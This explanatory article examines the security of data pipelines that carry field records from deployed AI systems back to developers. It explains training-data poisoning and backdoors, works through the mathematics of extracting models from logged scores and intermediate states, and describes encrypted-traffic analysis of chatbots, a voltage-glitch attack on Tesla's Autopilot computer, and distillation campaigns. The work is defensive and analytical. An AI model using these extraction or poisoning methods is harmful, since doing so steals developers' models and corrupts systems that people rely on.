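# Securing the Data Pipelines of Deployed AI Systems: Reverse Engineering, Data Poisoning and Batched Updates

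## What fielded AI systems record, and why the records need protecting

Data pipeline security for AI protects the records that AI systems make of their own operation and send back to the people who test and train them. Many AI systems in use, such as drones, cars, medical devices and programs on a server, log what they sense and do. Engineers need these logs to find faults and build the next version. An adversary who can read the logs may work out, at least in part, how the system reaches its decisions, and one who can change them may shape how the next version behaves.

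A unit is one deployed copy of a system, and a fleet is all the units that run versions of the same system. A unit's field records are the data it stores about its own operation.

### One record, from the camera to the archive

Suppose a power company flies a drone along its lines to look for damage. The drone passes a pylon with a bird's nest on it. Its vision model scores the nest 0.55 for "cracked insulator" and 0.41 for "nest", so it wrongly reports a cracked insulator.

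The record of that mistake reaches the engineers in five stages, which together make up the data pipeline. The drone's software collects the camera frame, the position and time, the label with its scores, and perhaps some of the intermediate numbers the model computed between picture and label. It records this data on a memory card. A person or program then collates the data, putting it in order and joining related records. In this case, a technician reviews the flight, sees the nest and adds the right answer. The company transmits the result to the drone's maker, which stores it in an archive with the flights of all its other customers.

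The five stages come from *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centres. The report lists the stages without defining them, and the boundaries between them blur in real systems. A car may transmit its records while it drives and leave its maker to collate them. A chatbot runs on a company's servers, so its records may hardly travel.

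Engineers can use the drone's record to diagnose the error, test new versions of the model and train the next one. From the picture and the label alone, they know only that this input produced this error, but the intermediate data help them find the cause. If the model drew its box around the right object and then scored it badly, the fault lies in the classifying step, and two scores so close together suggest that the model has seen too few nests. The maker can also add the frame to a collection of hard cases and check each new version against it. A regression test, by contrast, checks that an update has not damaged abilities the earlier version had. Finally, the frame and the technician's correction together make a training example, from which the next version can learn what a nest looks like.

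Porter and colleagues would rely on field records for testing far more heavily than this. Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. For these, they propose that testers certify the least risky ability first. The fielded unit would then record what it would have done with the riskier ones, without acting on it. In one of their examples, an autonomous fighter aircraft approved only for reconnaissance logs the electronic attacks it would have chosen. Evaluators would study those logs before allowing such attacks, at first with a human approving each one. A false log could therefore lead evaluators to certify an unsafe weapon or hold back a sound one.

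### Training, inference and the two kinds of access

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values inside it, its weights. Write x for an input, y for an output and w for the weights. During inference, when the drone is at work, the weights normally stay fixed and the model computes

y = f(x; w).

Training runs the other way. The developer supplies n examples with their right answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a program searches for weights that make the total error

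L(w) = Σ loss(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

as small as it can. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the right one.

These two lines can describe both attacks. Adversaries with read access to field records have many pairs of an input and the model's answer to it. They can train their own model until it gives nearly the same answers, which is called model extraction. The copy will be most reliable in the kinds of situation that the fleet has met and logged, so it is more likely to be partial than perfect. Adversaries with write access can change the pairs that go into the sum, so that the search settles on different weights. This is data poisoning, and it requires no access to the weights themselves. It can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. If the false pairs enter the test collection instead, they change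 the measured error but not the weights.

Write access covers adding, altering, deleting and reordering records, as well as staging what a unit senses. For example, someone who hangs a fake insulator from a pylon has written to the drone's records without touching a computer.

Security engineers commonly classify harms to data by which of three properties they break. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that the data remain complete and unaltered except where someone with permission changes them. Availability means that the people who need the data can get them in time. A jammed radio link or a wiped memory card breaks availability, and the engineers may then never learn about the nest. Engineers can check a record's integrity later by using its provenance, which is the verifiable history of its source, its time and every change to it.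 This check does not detect a staged scene, because the record is an unaltered recording of what was in front of the camera.

### IDA's case for built-in recording

Porter and colleagues wrote for people who test military systems and must vouch for decisions without being able to see how the systems make them. They propose a "built-in infrastructure for recording data", or BIRD, in which units record data about themselves and a secure pipeline carries the data to testers and developers. They want BIRD included in the formal requirements of virtually every military system that uses AI or acts autonomously.

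Human observers cannot do this recording, they argue, partly because there is too much to record. A drone that classifies ten frames a second makes 36,000 classifications in an hour. Human notes are also too coarse. "Nest on pylon, overcast" could describe thousands of images with different pixels, which the model may classify differently. Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input will seem random to a tester who compares its outputs with the notes, and the tester will struggle to reproduce the error. Observers also cannot see the model's intermediate steps.

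Deployed AI systems therefore need cognitive instrumentation, the built-in recording of their intermediate decision steps as well as their inputs and outputs. Deciding what to record is hard in a large neural network, because nobody can say in advance which layers or nodes matter for the final answer, or how. Porter and colleagues therefore favour systems built from modules whose outputs people can understand, so that one module passes "insulator, cracked" to another that decides whether to circle back. Testers can then step backward through the modules, varying pieces of the recorded data until they find where the error began. For systems that learn by trial and reward, Porter and colleagues concede that what to record, and where, needs more research. They do not discuss the security risk of readable records. A log that a tester can easily interpret is presumably easier for an intruder to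 interpret as well.

The instrumentation also has to scale up and down, so the design cannot fix the list of channels at the start. Early in testing, nobody knows which variables matter, so testers may have to capture all of them. Once they understand the system better, they can cut back, perhaps to a core set of channels after fielding. When an update or an accident raises a new question, they need different variables. For a similar reason, Porter and colleagues argue for building the rest of the pipeline early. They write that leaving it until the system is mature "courts chaos", as experience with other software-heavy programmes shows.

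The hooks that extract data from a system can also insert it. Porter and colleagues see a use for this in exercises, where a unit could respond to simulated targets as if they were real. They acknowledge in a footnote that inserting data this way opens a possible route of attack, and they would weigh the risk case by case. The recording equipment therefore needs protection as well as the records.

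### The three claims and the evidence behind them

In the IDA report, Porter and colleagues argue briefly that all five stages must be secure, because read access could let an adversary "at least partially reverse engineer our systems" and write access could let them "poison training and/or evaluation". They also say the Department of Defense should batch what its systems learn unless it wants each unit to have "idiosyncratic capabilities and weaknesses". In a batched update, developers train one model version centrally on pooled records, test it and release it to many units. The alternative is continuous learning, in which a unit changes its own model during operation without a separate test and release.

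The authors present batching here as a way to keep a fleet uniform, without citing a source. They cite one source for both the read and write claims, *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019), which summarises a workshop that the US National Academies held in Berkeley, California, in December 2018. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for the workshop. The proceedings record talks by individual specialists, with no agreed finding, and according to a notice at the front, the Academies do not endorse the speakers' statements.

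The talks support the write claim. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland described adding a slightly altered picture of a frog, correctly labelled as a frog, to a model's training data. The alteration is too small for a human auditor to notice, but it makes the model's internal representation of the frog almost identical to that of a particular picture of an airplane. Training on the altered picture shifts the boundary between the model's categories, so the model then classifies the airplane as a frog too. One such picture was enough when the developer retrained only the final layers of a ready-made network. When the developer retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 pictures to succeed roughly 70 percent of the time. Goldstein listed "harvesting system inputs" among the ways such attacks come about, which is the closest any of these speakers came to discussing the records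 of fielded units.

Joysula Rao of IBM added that poisoning is hard to catch because a model with a backdoor does well on standard training and validation samples and misbehaves only when the trigger appears. The best detection methods of the time required training data that the defender already trusted, a requirement that a maker cannot meet if it cannot vouch for its archive. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, considered poisoning especially hard to defend against when the data come from crowds or when the attacker is an insider. Both difficulties apply to some extent to a fleet in many customers' hands.

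The same source gives much less support for the read claim. Rao named the theft of data and models as a threat and mentioned model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct a typical member of one of its categories. Song explained how an attacker could query a language model trained on emails and recover social security and credit card numbers. Model inversion and Song's attack both use a model to recover data, whereas IDA's claim is about using data to recover a model. The proceedings offer little on this beyond an unexplained table entry, "extraction attacks in learning models", under the name of Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM.

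Song's remarks on black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the model's internals, are more relevant. Attackers who can query a model can estimate how its output responds to small changes in the input, and more queries let them craft less noticeable deceptions. A stolen log resembles a set of queries that someone else has already made. It is less useful than direct access because the thief did not choose the queries, but it may contain a great many of them, and with cognitive instrumentation it also records some of how the model reached its outputs.

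The citation also gives little support for IDA's phrase about poisoning evaluation, which implies that an attacker falsifies the test data. None of these three speakers described such an attack. Rao's backdoor shows only that a test with untampered data can miss a poisoned model.

One participant, Anthony Hoogs of the software company Kitware, was not convinced that machine learning brings significant new weaknesses of this sort to intelligence work, though he was concerned about unvetted data. He had built image analysis tools for US fisheries centres, which collect their own underwater pictures and so know where every picture came from. He thought this made the system more robust. His example is a good argument for controlling how data is collected, but it applies poorly to a military drone because the enemy controls part of what the drone sees.

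### Recording in current military practice

IDA made its recommendation in 2020, and the practice has since entered official guidance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a section on cognitive instrumentation, which it presents as an emerging method. It recommends embedding tools that capture data in real time during both testing and operation, including sensor readings, the system's internal model of its surroundings and how it reached a decision. Testers can use this data to tell whether a problem comes from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

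The same section also lists drawbacks: the instrumentation adds cost and complexity, the volume of data may overwhelm the people who analyse it, the logs may still fail to explain what an AI component did, and dedicated tools are lacking. The list does not include theft of the logs or tampering with them. Yet one benefit the Department of Defense cites is that cognitive instrumentation finds weaknesses in a system's processing that an enemy could exploit. An enemy would therefore have reason to steal a log that reveals those weaknesses to testers.

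The US Navy has begun to collect such data at sea. In March 2026 Applied Intuition announced that it had delivered the first Data Edge Collection Kit, or DECK, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development*. The kit uses sensors to gather thousands of hours of information about a ship's surroundings. It then processes the information for AI development and supplies it for updating other systems on board. In February John Phelan, as Secretary of the Navy, said that the kit turns ships into "learning systems, not static platforms". Jason Brown, who runs Applied Intuition's defence business, compared it with the data collection behind driverless cars and told DefenseScoop that "everything that's out there in the operating environment should be gathering data".

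That ambition makes all three IDA claims more important. Other navies operate around a warship and can choose what they show its sensors. The article does not describe how the Navy protects the data, or specify whether each update is tested centrally before it reaches a ship or whether ships will come to differ from one another.

### Who can reach a record at each stage

The people who can access a record change as it moves. The table describes a plausible arrangement for the survey drone, whose maker pools records from many customers. In a military programme, other people would fill the same roles.

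| Stage | Who can normally read | Who can normally write | What an attacker gains there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | The drone's software; technicians with a diagnostic connection | The drone's software; anyone who can place something in front of its sensors | Reading: raw inputs and intermediate states. Writing: staged scenes that enter the record as genuine |
| Record | The operator and repair staff; anyone who gets hold of the drone, if the card lacks encryption | The logging software; repair staff | Reading: one unit's history. Writing: altered or missing entries from that unit |
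| Collate | Reviewers, labelling contractors and their software | The same people, who add corrections and labels | Reading: inputs paired with right answers. Writing: false labels on real pictures |
| Transmit | Sender and receiver; network carriers too, if the link lacks encryption | The sender; an interceptor, if the receiver does not check for changes | Reading: copies of passing records. Writing: forged, delayed or missing records |
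| Store | Testers, trainers and administrators | Administrators and the software that admits new records | Reading: the pooled history of the fleet. Writing: influence over the next version and the tests it must pass |

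## How adversaries get to read the records

An adversary can read field records on a captured or discarded unit, on the network between the unit and its maker, in the archive, or at a company that handles the data for the maker. Researchers have shown that the first three routes work on real products, and criminals have used the fourth. Not all of these cases would help equally with model extraction, because it needs inputs paired with the model's outputs. Leaked location histories and phone numbers can seriously harm the people concerned while revealing almost nothing about a model.

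The cases also differ in whether anyone misused the data. In most of them, security researchers found the weakness and told the owner. These cases prove that an outsider could have read the records, but not that an adversary did.

### On a captured or discarded unit

In the IDA report, Porter and colleagues point out that a captured AI system, unlike a prisoner, cannot refuse to answer questions. A drone, for example, will process whatever its captors show it. They argue that encrypting the software does not fully solve this, because captors who cannot inspect the model can still query it until they have enough inputs and outputs to recreate it. An adversary who captures a unit therefore gets the records already on it and can produce more by querying the model. Porter and colleagues advise testers to assume that an adversary will eventually obtain a copy of a fielded model.

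In December 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin described how they had taken control of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant. According to the abstract of their talk, the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they could extract arbitrary code and user data, along with a key that identifies that computer to Tesla's servers. They worked on a circuit board from a scrapped car and shared their findings with Tesla, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Chaos Computer Club Congress*. They could also retrieve a video with GPS coordinates that a previous owner had deleted, according to SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'*.

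The attack interferes with a check the computer makes when it starts. A security processor reads a certificate from a memory chip and compares it with a fingerprint stored in the processor. If the two match, the processor accepts any software signed under that certificate. The researchers put their own certificate on the memory chip and cut the processor's supply voltage for an instant during the comparison. Usually this has no effect or restarts the computer, but occasionally the processor accepts their certificate.

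*Glitching AP4*, the slides of a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that much the same attack works on the newer version of the computer. They succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts. At about 33 attempts a second, that is roughly one success every six seconds. They measured this on a single chip, after removing components from the board and wiring in a small hobbyist controller, so an attacker needs the unit in hand and some soldering skill.

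Tesla encrypts the weights of its driving models and decrypts them only inside the secure memory of a dedicated processor. But another processor on the board holds the decrypted key to the weights in its own memory, so Kühnapfel and colleagues list that key among the things an attacker can extract. They also list the key that protects the computer's stored data, with a question mark. The chip's most basic keys seem to be safe. The slides show no decrypted weights, but the researchers name the weights as the property most at risk.

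Someone who had the weights would not need to rebuild the model from records. The recovered video is less useful for rebuilding it because it contains inputs without the model's answers, though someone who controlled the computer could presumably run the footage through the model and collect its answers. Researchers did all of this work in a laboratory, and there is no evidence of misuse. The newer computer had no added protection against the attack, but Tesla introduced that computer in 2023, the year of the first talk, so its design is poor evidence of how the company responded.

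### On the network, despite encryption

Encryption hides the contents of a message but usually not its length or the moment of sending. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, commonly produces an encrypted message as long as the original plus a fixed amount C:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Chatbots are especially exposed because many send each token, a word or fragment of a word, as soon as the model produces it. Anyone watching the connection then sees a sequence of packet sizes that vary with the lengths of the tokens. In 2024 Roy Weiss and two colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from such a sequence. They reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

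In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer, such as an internet provider, could pick out encrypted conversations on one chosen topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the time between packets, keeping 20 of the 100 versions back for testing.

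The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 percent when a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm. Guessing would score about 50 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were between 82 and 84 percent for Google's Gemini models, which sent their tokens in larger groups, and lowest, at 71 percent, for one of Amazon's Nova models. In a further test on one model, accuracy kept rising as the researchers added recorded traffic.

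Because the target topic would be much rarer in real traffic, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results onto a stream with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, they calculated that an observer could identify a fifth of the target conversations with 100 percent precision, meaning that every flagged conversation would be on the target topic. In its blog post on the attack, Microsoft (2025) calls this a practical threat but warns that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

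The warning matters because a single false alarm changes these figures sharply. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the projected precision falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the observer aims to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. Suppose the test set held a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,340, and the classifier wrongly flagged one of them. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce 4.27 false alarms against an expected 0.5 hits, for a precision of 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5 percent. A projected precision of 100 percent may therefore mean only that the classifier raised no false alarm in a couple of thousand tries. The study shows convincingly that the topic leaks, but it cannot establish how reliable mass surveillance would be.

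The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed countermeasures between August and October. Some other providers declined to deploy any, and some never answered. All the accuracy figures for the 28 models predate those countermeasures.

An eavesdropper may also be able to tell which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten openly available models. Their classifier used only packet sizes, directions and timing, and it identified the right model 97.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as code generation or summarising, with 76.7 percent accuracy. When several AI agents worked together, it identified the type of task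 with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. The observer in these experiments already had labelled traffic from every candidate model and knew where each exchange began and ended, advantages that a real eavesdropper would have to a lesser degree.

An adversary can't train a copy of a model from just a topic or the model's name. Weiss's method recovers some of the answers, but the adversary would also need the prompts. Pouryousef and colleagues mention a newer attack, NetEcho, that reconstructs both, so this limit may not last. A drone that uploads a whole day's records in one encrypted file would probably leak less than a chatbot, because an observer would see one total size instead of a sequence of sizes that follows the model's output. Both the Microsoft study and the benchmark used traffic that the researchers generated themselves, so they demonstrate a weakness, not an actual case of spying.

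### In the archive

Porter and colleagues note that an adversary who wants to design inputs that fool a model needs either the model or massive quantities of its inputs and outputs, which may take time to collect. An archive that pools a whole fleet's records could save the adversary most of that time.

Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, left such an archive accessible to outsiders. The news magazine Der Spiegel and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported the exposure in December 2024. According to Flüpke and Kreil's *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is"), a Cariad application had a diagnostic page that nobody had switched off, and the page returned a copy of the application's memory. The copy contained login details that led to the company's cloud storage, which held 9.5 terabytes of status messages from 807,357 electric cars. The messages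 gave positions accurate to about ten centimetres for 468,721 of the cars and to about ten kilometres for the others. Separate files contained more than 600,000 entries with customers' names and email addresses, some with a phone number or home address.

Investigators could see from this where a person lived, worked and took their children to school. They could also track Hamburg's police cars and identify people who worked for the intelligence services. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024) reports that the data had been open for months.

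An anonymous whistleblower discovered the data, according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, and the club informed the company. Cariad reacted within hours and closed the gap, though Flüpke and Kreil say that someone forgot to disable one of the compromised passwords. In a statement quoted by Evertiq, Volkswagen said the club had reached individual customers' data only by bypassing several security mechanisms, which took considerable expertise and time. Reaching the data did take several steps, but the tools in the slides are ordinary, such as a program that searches a file for readable text. Cariad said it had no sign that anyone apart from the club had read the data, although its analysis was unfinished.

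The company had collected the data to improve its batteries and their software, so this was a working pipeline that carried field records back to developers. The records covered positions, charging, battery temperature, ignition and warning lights, but not the decisions of a driving model, and an adversary could not use them to rebuild one. Such a leak from a military fleet would still be serious, since positions alone can reveal where units are based and how they move.

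The following month, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that could be reached from the internet without a password. They found it within minutes of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, secret keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz alerted it. The log entries went back to 6 January 2025, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings, according to BeyondMachines' *Researchers discover DeepSeek servers exposed unprotected leaking sensitive records*, but this does not establish how long the database had been open.

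The chat histories would help with model extraction only if they included the model's replies as well as the users' prompts. A line in a log is not a whole conversation, so the number of usable prompt-reply pairs may have been far below a million. The secret keys could have let an intruder into other parts of DeepSeek's systems. SecurityWeek noted that outsiders could run arbitrary commands on the database. With the full control that Wiz described, an intruder could presumably have altered or deleted records as well as read them. It remains unproven that anyone other than Wiz read, altered or deleted any records.

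### Through insiders and suppliers

Reviewers and labelling contractors can read records without any attack, because their work requires access to them. If the survey drone's maker hires an outside firm to label its pictures, an intruder can also read them by breaking into the firm's computers or compromising software the firm has installed.

In spring 2026 attackers reached Mercor, a large supplier of training data, in this last way. Mercor recruits specialists, including doctors and lawyers, to produce data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Attackers had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor said it was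 one of thousands of organisations affected. According to teiss, a group called TeamPCP is suspected of writing the code, while an extortion group has made competing claims.

Researchers found the weaknesses at Tesla, Volkswagen and DeepSeek, but criminals broke into Mercor, and it is less clear what they took. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) reports that data allegedly stolen from the company appeared on a leak site, including internal messages and videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors. The criminals reportedly took four terabytes in all, including database records and source code. If the videos are genuine, they are full field records, because they show both what people said to a deployed AI system and how it responded. A competitor could use them to imitate how Mercor's system conducts a conversation, but not to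 copy the models of Mercor's customers.

Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports, more serious for those customers, that the breach compromised datasets some of them used and information about their secret projects. An adversary with such a dataset could train on the same examples without first having to collect a model's answers. After the breach, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

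By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over the exposure of contractors' personal information, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored them and shared their data improperly. Screenshots taken during labelling could show the task, so even a leak of workers' records may reveal some of a customer's training data.

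## How records reveal the model that produced them

Someone who obtains field records may want any of three things from them. A competitor may want a model that does the same job, so it can sell a similar product without paying for the research. It may also want the original model's parameters (its weights and other adjustable values), or at least facts about its design. An enemy may want only inputs that make the model fail, such as a paint scheme that hides a truck from a drone.

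These goals require a copy to resemble the original in different ways. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy from fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some kind of task. A faithful copy gives nearly the same answer as the original to every valid input, including those the original gets wrong. If the survey drone's model and a copy each label 95 percent of pictures correctly but make their mistakes on different pictures, they disagree about 10 percent of the pictures. This would matter little to a competitor, but an enemy could not use the copy to find the original's mistakes.

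### Scores, probabilities and labels

How good a copy can be depends heavily on which fields the log contains, and a very small model shows this exactly. Take a classifier that receives 20 measurements, x₁ to x₂₀, and sorts each case into one of three classes. For each class k it multiplies every measurement by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

zₖ = wₖ,₁x₁ + … + wₖ,₂₀x₂₀ + bₖ

The class with the highest raw score z becomes the label. Each class has 20 weights and one constant, so the model has 3 × 21 = 63 parameters.

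If the log holds the measurements and the three raw scores, each record supplies three equations in which only the parameters are unknown. Twenty-one records therefore give 63 equations for 63 unknowns. Put the records side by side in a matrix X, with each column holding one record's 20 measurements and a 1 for the constant. Put the scores in a matrix Z and the unknown parameters in a matrix A. Then

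Z = AX, so A = ZX⁻¹

The inverse exists as long as no column of X is a linear combination of the others. Twenty-one copies of the same record would fail this condition, but 21 varied records usually meet it and so give the thief the exact model.

Many systems log probabilities instead of raw scores. The usual conversion raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another:

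log(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂

Probabilities therefore determine the differences between scores, but not the scores themselves. Three scores have only two independent differences, so 21 records now determine 42 numbers instead of 63. More records would not recover the scores, because adding the same weights and constant to all three classes changes every score by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged.

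For the same reason, someone can copy the model's behaviour exactly without the missing numbers. The 42 differences are enough to compute the model's probabilities for any input, even though the original parameters cannot be recovered from them.

Rounding is a bigger obstacle. If the drone's 0.55 for "cracked insulator" and 0.41 for "nest" are probabilities rounded to two decimal places, the difference between the raw scores could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.32. The thief can partly make up for this by collecting more records and looking for the parameters that best fit them all.

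Labels reveal much less. From the label "cracked insulator", a thief learns only that this class scored higher than the other two, which gives two inequalities and no equation. Each inequality narrows the range of possible parameters, but no number of them can determine the parameters exactly, because doubling all 63 parameters doubles every score without changing any label.

The thief also cannot tell exactly where the model switches from one label to another. Suppose two records differ only in one measurement, and the model labelled the case "nest" at 3.1 and "cracked insulator" at 3.4. The switch happens somewhere between those values, and the thief can't place it more precisely until another record falls in the gap.

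### Why intermediate states make deep networks easier to recover

A deep network applies many layers of this kind in turn. Each layer computes weighted sums and passes them through a fixed curve, called the activation function s:

h₁ = s(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = s(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on

A thief who has only the inputs and final outputs has to find the weights of every layer at once. The equations are no longer linear, and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. In practice the thief would train a new network on the records and accept an approximation.

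Researchers have done better than this on small networks by choosing their queries. Carlini and colleagues trace research on stealing models through queries back to Tramèr and colleagues (2016). Milli and colleagues (2019) then showed how to reconstruct a two-layer network almost bit for bit if the attacker can compute how fast its output changes with each input. Jagielski and colleagues (2020) observed that an attacker can estimate those rates by querying pairs of nearly identical inputs. Later work extended the method to deeper networks.

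None of these methods scaled to commercial language models, which are far larger and contain components the methods cannot handle. Language models also take words as inputs, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount.

Logged intermediate states remove much of the difficulty because they split the problem into one set of equations per layer. A thief who has both x and h₁ needs to find only W₁ and b₁ to explain the step between them. A network with 20 inputs, 50 units in a middle layer and 3 raw output scores has 50 × 21 = 1,050 parameters in the first layer and 3 × 51 = 153 in the second, or 1,203 in all. If the activation function can be reversed, 21 suitable records determine the first layer and 51 determine the second. The same 51 records could serve for both.

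ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative sum with zero, so a logged zero shows only that the sum was not positive. The thief therefore needs 21 suitable records for each of the 50 units, all of them records in which that unit produced a positive number. This takes more data, but the equations remain linear.

The calculation assumes that the log contains every number in the layer at nearly full precision and that the thief knows how the layers connect. A maker that logs only a few channels reveals much less. In a large model, recovering any stretch of layers between two logged points is still a nonlinear problem, though a smaller one than recovering the whole network.

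The modular systems that IDA recommends are simpler to reverse engineer from their logs. Suppose the drone's decision to circle back depends almost entirely on the vision module's score and the battery charge. A reader who tabulates the log might find that the drone circles back whenever the score exceeds 0.5 and the battery is at least 30 percent full. If the log left out the score, the reader would have to work out the rule from pictures and flight paths.

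### How score vectors reveal the size of a language model

The last step of a language model resembles the linear classifier above, but with tens of thousands of classes. The model first computes its hidden state, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It then multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a raw score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width: in Meta's first Llama models, released in 2023, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192.

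If a thief places the score vectors from n records side by side in a matrix Q, then

Q = WH

where H contains the n hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others. The rank of Q cannot exceed h, because every score vector is a mixture of the h columns of W. With a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, for instance, each vector has five numbers, but after two independent vectors every further one is a combination of those two. The thief keeps adding records until the rank stops rising, and the number at which it stops is the width.

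Rounding errors obscure the matrix's rank, so Carlini and colleagues look for a sharp drop in its singular values, which measure how much of the data lies in each independent direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 score vectors were enough. The method's estimate was within one of the stated width for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

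The same data also yield the matrix W, though only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. With OpenAI's approval, the researchers recovered this matrix, the model's last layer, from the older commercial models ada and babbage for under $20. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

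Those services returned only a few of the highest scores, so the researchers had to design extra queries to work out the rest. A thief with a log of full score vectors could skip that stage. The researchers calculated the width using random prompts, so ordinary records should also work if they are varied enough. If they all concern similar situations, the rank gives only a minimum for the width. The log would need scores only for a fixed set of tokens larger than the width, not for the whole vocabulary. A model produces one score vector for each token it writes, so even a width of 8,192 would require only a few thousand words of replies.

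If the log also contained the hidden states, the thief could solve Q = WH for W without the unknown mixing. But even an exact copy of the last layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, that layer has about 131 million parameters, roughly 2 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Reading a log compared with querying the model

Attackers who can query a model can choose the most informative inputs. In the earlier example, where the label changes somewhere between 3.1 and 3.4, they would try 3.25 and then keep halving the remaining gap. Ten queries would reduce the gap from 0.3 to about 0.0003. Attackers who can only read the logs have to wait for a record that happens to fall in the gap. If only one record in 10,000 does, they will need about 10,000 records on average to narrow it further.

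The log reader also sees the inputs that the system actually meets, such as pylons in real weather, which an outsider might struggle to imitate. Reading the records costs nothing per answer and involves no queries that could make the maker suspicious. The reader can also set some records aside to test the copy. If the copy agrees with the original on 980 of 1,000 such records, it will probably agree about 98 percent of the time in similar conditions.

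*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers can help one another, describes a way for two attackers to use the same query logs. An attacker searching for an input that fools a model may send many queries and normally discards all but the successful one. The discarded queries and answers are useful to someone who wants to copy the model, so the two could share the cost of the queries or trade the data.

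Buying other people's conversations with AI models is the nearest commercial parallel to an adversary who reads a fleet's records without interacting with the fleet, and it may already be happening. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes these purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks. A company can close an account that sends strange queries, but it may never learn that two other parties have exchanged a file of conversations.

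### Training on a rival's outputs

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2026 several American companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling the American companies' models without permission. The alleged scale suggests that records of a model's answers are very valuable.

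Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three of the accused companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

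OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed in September and describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI hides from users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives figures for that campaign and for another that Anthropic reported. The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

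| Accused | Period | Alleged scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts | Anthropic's letter, in Music Business Worldwide |
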